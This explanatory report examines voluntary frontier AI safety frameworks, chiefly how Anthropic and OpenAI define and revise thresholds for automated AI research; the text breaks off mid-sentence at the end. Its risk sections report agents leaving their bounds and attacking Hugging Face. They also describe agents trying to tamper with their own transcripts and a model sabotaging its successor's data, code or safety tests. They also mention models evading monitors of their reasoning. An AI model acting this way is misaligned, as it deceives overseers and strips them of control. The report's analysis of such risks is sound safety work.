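# AI research thresholds and risk reports in voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

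## What are frontier safety frameworks, and why do they watch for automated AI research?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The frameworks are voluntary, and companies can revise their own. Typically the developer defines levels of ability in advance and attaches stronger precautions to each. Several of these levels concern weapons, such as help with making a dangerous pathogen. Another is the point at which AI systems can do, or greatly speed up, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Companies call this "AI R&D" or "AI self-improvement", though "automated AI research" is a plainer name.

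### The if-then logic

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of one company's framework. His one worked example is a model that could coach an untrained person through building a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting this coaching. It must also make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could get the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor store it until it can. If the model lacks the ability, the developer only has to test it.

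The ability in the "if" half is called a capability threshold, or a "tripwire" in Karnofsky's term. The measures in the "then" half are called safeguards or mitigations, such as security for the weights, monitoring, and limits on use. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models within months can accept the same commitment as people who doubt that such models will ever arrive. The doubters expect to do little more than run some tests.

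Those tests, called evaluations, are the weak point. To settle the weapons question, developers would have to give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because success would mean a real weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, most often questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is presumably far from the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it.

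Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem. Announcing the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company also supported a slower laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would be a clear public signal that governments and rivals could act on, but it says this mostly did not happen.

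### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company wanted a way to plan for risks that did not yet exist but might appear quickly, and it hoped competitors would copy the idea. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the early OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks tied particular precautions to particular levels, while Google DeepMind's listed options to be matched to levels case by case.

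Governments then turned the practice into something like a norm. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory without a framework promised to publish one, and to explain at what point severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that point.

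Compliance has been decent but incomplete. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI in 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks. But companies can strengthen or weaken their voluntary promises. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

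Developers report how they apply their frameworks in two kinds of document. A system card is published when a model is released and gives the model's test results and other safety findings. A risk report is published periodically and assesses how much risk remains across a developer's models and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the rewritten policy, and the company expects to publish one every three to six months. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. This is important for automated AI research because a company can use its best model for its own research well before releasing it, and a document published at release would come late.

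### Why research gets a threshold of its own

Safety frameworks watch for automated AI research because of what it could lead to. A model does no direct harm by improving other models, and much of what it produces may be welcome. In its Risk Report, Anthropic considers models that could do most or all of the research in fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself. Its "best working guess" is that this kind of automation is the threat most likely to transform the world. The company gives no probability and reports that its staff have no consensus on one. It says only that very large harms are "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in these fields.

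AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, gathers the companies' published figures. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, and the share of research work that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and people there still set the higher-level direction.

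Harm could come from all this in four main ways.

AI progress might outpace safety work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a case in which years of advances arrive within months. Dangerous abilities would then come sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them or to agree not to build them. Defences might keep up in computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital and AI could speed up both. Keeping up would be harder in biology. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. A model with strong biological skills could also appear before the safeguards against its misuse.

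Power might also shift suddenly between companies or between states. Anthropic gives the example of an authoritarian government whose lead in AI compounds and becomes a lead in science, then in warfare and surveillance of its citizens. Chan and colleagues add that rivals who foresaw such a lead would have a reason to threaten or attack first. They also worry about domestic politics, where courts, legislatures and competing firms can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A group with secret access to a much stronger AI system might escape that restraint without needing any weapon at the start.

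Automated AI research also creates the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could compromise the successor it helps to build. It could corrupt the training data or leave hidden flaws in the code. It could also distort the tests people use to judge whether the successor is safe, leaving the developer with a flawed model and without the means of noticing. Pistillo and colleagues call the repetition of this process a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation passes its faults to a more capable one.

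The conditions for a model to corrupt its successor are partly in place, though this remains a forecast for now. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Standard alignment tests have also failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The recent incidents involve agents leaving their bounds and interfering with the record, not corrupting a successor. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated with one another, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

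Anthropic treats this danger as a separate category, "high-stakes sabotage", partly because it can arise long before research is fully automated, once a model has wide access and some ability to act on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that some of its models already had both, although it put the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

Internal models could also be stolen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes them as high-value targets and considers insiders who work with foreign governments or criminal organisations. Stealing a model that can do AI research is more serious than stealing a chatbot, because the thief could use it to build the next model without whatever safeguards the first developer had in place. Making full use of the stolen model would take a great many chips, so the thief is more likely to be a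 state than a criminal gang. States are also the hardest attackers to keep out. Anthropic quotes a judgement from the research institute RAND that security against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions is "currently not possible".

### How fast could it go?

Outrunning safety work and upsetting the balance of power both depend on AI progress speeding up a lot. There are serious reasons to doubt that it will, and Chan and colleagues set them out fairly although they are worried themselves. (Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

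People hope for or fear a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and these add to the workforce again. One obstacle is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The loop speeds up if each improvement adds enough research labour to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one, and fades if it doesn't. Economists express this as a single number, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the number is above one and dies away if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. At those values, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, so the tenfold figure is best read as an illustration.

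Other constraints could slow or prevent a runaway acceleration. Testing new ideas takes computing power. Based on the limited data available, a runaway acceleration through software alone is impossible if the necessary experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, no matter how quickly it is designed. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

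They are also unsure about the consequences. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains. It might also speed up safety research.

These doubts are about speed, so they are much less relevant to the worries about corrupted successors and theft. Pistillo and colleagues explicitly argue that the danger from misalignment grows as companies delegate more work and review less of it, whether or not progress ever explodes. A developer could therefore reasonably doubt that progress will explode and still want the threshold.

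### Faster researchers and faster progress

AI can make researchers more productive while barely speeding up AI progress, though the two effects are easy to confuse.

If a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, an AI system that doubles the speed of coding shortens the project by only a quarter. Even if the system wrote the code instantly, the project would still take half as long as before, because the experiments would not run any faster. Finishing a project sooner also may not improve the next model by much, if the ideas behind the project were weak or gains have become harder to find.

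The February Risk Report contains both kinds of measurement. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and their median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had raised their productivity by 100%. The company's best estimate was that its models had kept improving at a fairly steady rate over the same months. Both estimates are uncertain, since individual answers to the survey ranged from 30% to 700% and Anthropic had low confidence in its estimate of the trend. Still, a large productivity gain alongside steady progress is what one would expect if waiting, rather than typing, was the main constraint.

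In a note of 2 April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy's wording about doubling the rate of progress could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant progress in the overall capabilities of AI. A company can therefore truthfully report that its staff get twice as much done and still fall short of the threshold. Progress in capabilities is also much harder to measure than staff output, because someone has to quantify how fast models are improving and then work out how much of the improvement is due to AI and how much to more chips, money and people.

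## How does Anthropic define its threshold?

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research depends mainly on how fast AI capabilities are improving, though the company started with a different test. It has reworded the threshold or its predecessor five times since its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and the latest changes significantly change what counts as crossing it.

### From self-copying models to the pace of progress

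Anthropic's September 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest rule covered autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, keep itself running there and get round obstacles without human help. A model with that ability would have needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic dropped this rule in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but had since decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify the stricter safeguards. Autonomous replication became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and quicker preparation.

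The October 2024 revision also introduced the first threshold for AI research, covering systems that could "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic feared that such systems would bring unpredictable advances faster than it could evaluate them. It also thought that automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other sciences. At the same time, it stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms. Instead, it had to make a positive case that each model was still well short of the threshold.

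In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It would reach the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure of progress that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic made the change to clarify which abilities called for safeguards beyond its existing ones. The split was sensible, since a company might hand its junior research work to AI long before progress accelerated dramatically.

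In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the lower, entry-level threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old system of levels. Anthropic gave broader reasons for the rewrite, arguing that no single company can keep the overall risk from AI low while others press ahead, and that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. The new version dropped the entry-level threshold but kept the one for dramatic acceleration, which the February text described as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

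The April note that ruled out a doubling of researchers' productivity accompanied version 3.1 of the policy, which also changed the baseline. In February Anthropic had compared progress with a fixed historical period, which anyone with the right data can measure. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compares it with the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", a hypothetical rate that can't be observed. Anthropic called the April updates minor on its website but said in the changelog, more accurately, that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

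Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt mostly with outside review and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, returned to AI research and made the test harder to meet. Anthropic added a second baseline. It also now requires that a continuing trend seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, where the earlier wording was "could lead".

Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November. Zinner (2026) used that version in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* on 12 November and found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August Risk Report. Version 3.4 may soon be replaced. In early November, Anthropic told investors it was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News). On 30 November, the company paused the general release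 of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic lists the threshold under "automated R&D in key domains", a heading that covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now it evaluates only AI research, because it thinks current systems are probably strongest there, finds that field easier to assess, and expects that fast progress in AI could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

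Anthropic reaches its threshold if models could replace its researchers or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

To meet the replacement test, the models must be able to do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 million a day, for example, models that could do all their work for $5 million a day would qualify. Anthropic would not actually have to replace anyone, but the test is very demanding because the models must be a full substitute. Models that did 95% of the work and left people to choose the projects and catch the worst mistakes would fall short, even though they would already have transformed AI research. The acceleration test is therefore likely to matter sooner.

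That test has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

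Progress must reach twice the higher of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The three-generation rule makes the threshold slightly more cautious, because it prevents one unusually good model from setting a record that no later trend could double.

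### Why doubling 9 gives 81

To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become three times as efficient. The result is a ninefold "effective scaleup", meaning that the new model is as good as one trained with nine times the computing power and the previous year's methods.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. A normal year brings a 9-fold scaleup, so two bring a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Simply doubling the 9 gives an 18-fold scaleup, which is only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

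The example also shows roughly how much AI would have to contribute. AI systems doing research can improve methods quickly, but they can't quickly add chips. If computing power still grew threefold in the year, methods would have to become 27 times more efficient to reach 81 (3 × 27). That is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. A developer could also reach 81 by using 27 times as much computing power while its methods improved at the usual rate. Anthropic needs the condition about causes to keep this case from meeting the threshold, because the pace would have doubled without AI causing it.

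### Productivity and progress

A simple model shows how far apart productivity and progress can be when computing power is a bottleneck too. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the pace of progress depends equally on research labour (L) and on computing power for experiments (C):

pace = √(L × C)

If AI makes every researcher twice as productive and computing power stays the same, L doubles and the pace rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. To double the pace, AI would have to make researchers four times as productive. If labour had a weight of 0.3 and computing power a weight of 0.7, doubling productivity would raise the pace by only 23%, and doubling the pace would take roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

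A similar gap has appeared at Anthropic, whose research METR investigated for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. It also describes the most recent months, whereas the benchmark figure covers the period since October 2025, and the tools were weaker for much of that time.

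### The dispute over the July revision

The second baseline determines how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a developer measures capability on an index, and its fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was 10 points a year. Then chips run short, or the easy ideas run out, and without AI it would now manage only 5 points a year. AI doubles that to 10, so the rate of progress is the same as before, even though half of it now comes from AI.

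Under the April wording, this developer arguably met the threshold, because its 10 points a year were twice the 5 it would have expected without AI. Under the July wording it did not, because it would also have needed 20 points a year, twice its old record. The table compares this case with three others. All four use made-up figures and the same old record of 10 points a year. The table covers only the doubling, not the condition about causes.

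| Situation | Expected without AI | Actual progress | Doubling under April wording? | Doubling under July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, AI doubles progress | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Slowdown, AI doubles progress | 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Slowdown, AI quadruples progress | 5 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Chip boom, AI adds two thirds | 15 | 25 | No | No |

Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. If progress is steady or slowing, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue, as long as the other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution.

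One objection to the new wording is that a very large AI contribution can fall short of the threshold. If underlying progress slows by half, AI has to quadruple the pace before the developer meets the threshold. A company could have AI systems doing most of its research and truthfully report that it had not crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's reasoning works well for dangers that come from speed. If capabilities improve no faster than before, safety researchers and governments have as much time between advances as they used to. The April wording could also give silly results. A developer whose progress had almost stopped, at 1 point a year, would have met the doubling condition once AI raised it to 2, which is still too slow to count as an explosion.

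But the slowdown may not keep offsetting AI's contribution, because chip shortages end while AI tools keep getting better. If the shortage in the example ended, progress could jump from 10 points a year to 20 with no further improvement in AI, and the developer would have had no earlier warning from its threshold. Anthropic could in principle act sooner, because its policy also counts a doubling that it expects, but it would then have to forecast the end of a chip shortage, which is not much easier than measuring AI progress.

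The objection is even stronger for theft and sabotage, since neither depends much on the pace of progress. Anthropic has a separate category for sabotage that applies at any pace, but theft is less well covered. Some of the strictest protections against theft in Anthropic's recommendations are tied to the AI research threshold, although a thief gets the same model however fast its developer was progressing.

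The July wording is therefore a reasonable definition of runaway progress but a poor guide to how much of the research AI is doing. A developer needs to watch both. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in its policy, which says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Until February 2026 it had an earlier threshold, for entry-level research, but that was also hard to measure.

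The case of steady progress was hypothetical in 2026 because Anthropic's measured progress was speeding up, but the revision could still make a practical difference by raising the baseline. Zinner notes that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 had come mostly from causes other than AI. If that is right, and the faster pace lasted for three generations of models, that pace counts as progress without significant help from AI, and later progress has to be twice as fast to reach the threshold. The details also mattered because the new wording took effect a week before 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by that date.

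### Why the test is hard to apply

Anthropic says in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into something checkable. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress with the same staff and chips but without AI. The usual substitute for this baseline is an earlier trend extended forward, which assumes that everything else would have continued as before. If AI was already helping during the earlier period, the baseline is too high and the acceleration looks too small.

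The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 falls well inside that range, so the data are consistent with a company either not having reached the threshold or having passed it some time ago.

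The policy also requires a judgement about what caused the doubling, but the bar is fairly low, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Outsiders are less able to judge the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

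Better data would solve only part of the problem, because the causes multiply each other's effects. In the illustrative formula above, doubling both research labour and computing power doubles the pace, while doubling only one raises it by about 40%. If AI doubled the labour and a new data centre doubled the computing power, neither alone would have doubled the pace. Whether AI's contribution is "substantial" therefore depends on how that word is defined as well as on the facts.

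Trends also take time to show. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and normally gains 5 points on its index each time. If one model gains 10 points, that may be luck. After three such models the change is fairly clear, but by then the developer has made two years' progress in one year. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in filings for its planned share sale that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

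The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met before measurements are available. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, but a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner observes, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts for future models were among the material it kept METR from communicating.

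The day before the November announcement, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about the direction of the company's research. But the definition is odd, because Anthropic's policy calls a model "highly capable" if that model crosses the threshold, while a rate of progress belongs to a company or an industry. Under the acceleration test, Anthropic can therefore announce that it has met the threshold without naming any model that has.

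## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others define their thresholds?

OpenAI has two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reaches the lower one, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good engineer would. It reaches the upper one, Critical, when it can do the research itself or has made progress five times as fast. OpenAI released its first model rated High on 17 November 2026, a week after Anthropic announced it had met its own threshold. A company whose progress had only doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far short of Critical.

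### OpenAI's two levels

Both levels come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which also covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The first version put AI research in a broader category called "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. OpenAI split the category because it thought automated research posed a separate danger, a rapid rise in capabilities that would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo. It made self-copying a subject for further study and set no threshold for it. Anthropic had made much the same change six months earlier.

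OpenAI rates a model High if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. For example, a researcher who used to spend two weeks writing the code to test an idea could instead describe the experiment to a good engineer and start thinking about the next one. She would still choose the ideas and interpret the results, so High doesn't require a model that can run a research programme.

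The High threshold therefore concerns productivity, and its effect on progress could be modest. If computing power stays the same and adding one good engineer per researcher roughly doubles research labour, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast under the illustrative formula used earlier for Anthropic.

The threshold is easy to picture but hard to test. OpenAI can't hire a mid-career engineer for every researcher and compare the results. AI coding tools already existed in 2024, so the baseline probably includes a little AI help, and anyone who joined in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at OpenAI. The threshold also covers "every" researcher, but a model might greatly help those who write a lot of code and do little for those who mostly think about theory. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a large average gain would meet the threshold.

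Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs would count:

- The "leading indicator" is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The "lagging indicator" is that the model causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must also be able to sustain the faster pace for several months.

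In principle, the leading indicator gives a warning before progress speeds up, while the lagging indicator only confirms that it has. Either one is enough to meet the threshold, which makes it more cautious than its heading suggests. A superhuman agent would count even if it spent most of its time waiting for chips and progress hardly changed. A fivefold speed-up would also count if people still chose the projects, although few would call that fully automated research.

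OpenAI's baseline has one clear advantage over Anthropic's. Because it is fixed in 2024, nobody has to estimate how fast the company would be progressing without AI, and the baseline doesn't rise as progress speeds up. But more chips and staff since 2024 would also speed up progress, and only the word "causing" in OpenAI's definition excludes their effect. OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the speed-up the model must cause, whereas Anthropic at least requires a "substantial" part.

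### What five times faster means

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At the faster pace, the amount of progress made before OpenAI meets the lagging indicator depends heavily on how long "several months" is.

| Fivefold pace lasts for | Generations completed, at 4 weeks each | Time the same progress would take at the 2024 pace |
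|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 3 | 1 year 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 to 7 | 2 years 6 months |
| 9 months | nearly 10 | 3 years 9 months |

A fivefold speed-up is also much harder to achieve than a simple comparison with Anthropic's doubling implies. Under the illustrative formula, with computing power fixed, doubling the pace takes four times as much research labour and quintupling it takes 25 times as much. If labour has a weight of 0.3, doubling takes about 10 times as much labour and quintupling more than 200 times as much. These numbers are only as reliable as the formula, but they suggest that a company could spend a long time between the two thresholds if experiments are the bottleneck.

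Even the 20-week figure depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. It announced o3 later in December and released it in April 2025. The interval is 14 weeks from the o1 preview to the o3 announcement, 19 weeks between the full releases, and 31 weeks from the o1 preview to the o3 release. A fifth of the interval could therefore be anywhere from about three to six weeks. OpenAI's example fits the interval between full releases well, but a company under pressure could choose another.

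### Would the alarm come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post, argues that OpenAI would reach its Critical threshold far too late for the threshold to be useful. The post dismisses the leading indicator because a model that does AI research better than the best humans leaves little time to act. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator was met.

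In the estimate, "several months" means six, and the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold. The figure should therefore be five times six months, or two and a half years of progress. OpenAI would have made six months of that progress anyway, so the speedup adds two years.

But assuming a sudden jump favors OpenAI, as the author acknowledges. If the pace instead climbs steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, it averages three times normal, and the company makes three years' progress before the six months begin. By the end of the six months, it has made five and a half years' progress in 18 months. If the lagging indicator is read literally, the criticism is right and probably too mild.

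OpenAI has a partial defence, though. The High threshold is supposed to give early warning, and the post largely omits it. Reaching the Critical threshold can halt development, so it is reasonable to require strong evidence first. The framework also calls for additional safeguards on models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, so the company does not have to wait several months before acting. But OpenAI has not explained what such a forecast should be based on, which weakens this defence.

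### Can anyone measure it?

The other main complaint is that nobody could tell whether OpenAI had crossed its threshold. OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", and it doesn't give a test for a superhuman research scientist. A model might be superhuman in speed but not in judgement, or produce brilliant work at a cost no company would pay. (Anthropic's replacement test limits cost.) The complaint is especially awkward because OpenAI's own conditions for tracking a danger include being able to measure it.

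The post goes further and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be hidden by measurement error. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly training methods become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range.

This doesn't quite support the claim. Suppose OpenAI measured its pace once for 2024 and once for today, with independent errors as wide as Epoch's. A measured fivefold speed-up would then be compatible with a true speed-up of about 2 to 11 times. OpenAI could not distinguish a fivefold speed-up from a threefold one, but it could be confident that progress had accelerated. A measured doubling would be compatible with anything from no speed-up to more than fourfold. OpenAI's fivefold threshold therefore comes later than Anthropic's twofold threshold but is easier to detect. The author also argues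 that recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely, and this is a stronger point.

As a replacement, the author proposes a number that outsiders could check. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI would have to halt once an independent body found that this horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The author thinks this is perhaps two years away if the horizon doubles every three and a half months.

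The proposal is more concrete than OpenAI's wording, but it doesn't define "two months". Two years is nearly seven doublings, or growth of about 116-fold. This implies that models started at three-hour tasks if two months means about 350 working hours, or at nearly 13-hour tasks if it means two months around the clock. The choice changes the date of the halt by more than half a year. Testers would also need many tasks that take skilled people two months each, which would be slow and expensive to create. Still, a company and its critics could settle such details in advance, which is harder with "superhuman".

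The post also criticises OpenAI for evaluating its own work. In the system card for GPT-5.5, AI self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. OpenAI has since begun placing assessors from four organisations inside the company, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which measures how capable a model is.

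The post's last objection is to what it calls an "escape hatch", which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The conditions are stricter than the label suggests. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that it is not meaningfully raising the overall risk. However, OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and the clause fits automated research badly. A second model that helps terrorists make a weapon may add little risk if a rival's model already makes this easy, but a second company that automates its research with weak safeguards creates another system that could escape human control, even if a rival has already done the same.

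None of the comments on the post is identified as a reply from OpenAI. One commenter argued for an immediate pause, and the reply was that a future red line is easier to accept politically.

### Has the 2026 rewrite changed the levels?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but apparently it had not changed these two levels by mid-November. The announcement followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and early signs that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework and described new monitoring and security in detail, but gave no new wording for any threshold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the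 framework dated from 2023, though the self-improvement levels are from 2025.

Two later documents suggest that OpenAI kept using the 2025 version of its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the announcement of that version. The system card for OpenAI's November models rates them High or Critical under the same framework. In 2025, however, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical in any category.

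OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It places self-improvement under "loss of control" and sorts models into three tiers. At the second tier, a model is broadly as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. At the third tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control.

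None of these tiers depends on the pace of progress. A very capable model that is honest and easy to monitor could speed up research fivefold and be Critical under the Preparedness Framework without meeting the regulatory document's description of its top tier. The regulatory document also sets a lower threshold for severe harm. It requires more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "tier" reported by OpenAI therefore may not correspond to High or Critical for self-improvement.

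### Where OpenAI's models stand

OpenAI's ratings changed quickly in 2026. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three models in that family below High for self-improvement, though OpenAI was treating them as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first externally released model at High for self-improvement. This implies that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was below High when it was released on 3 September. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time as GPT-6.2 Astra, was also below High.

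OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations behind this rating. As thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes them, there are five:

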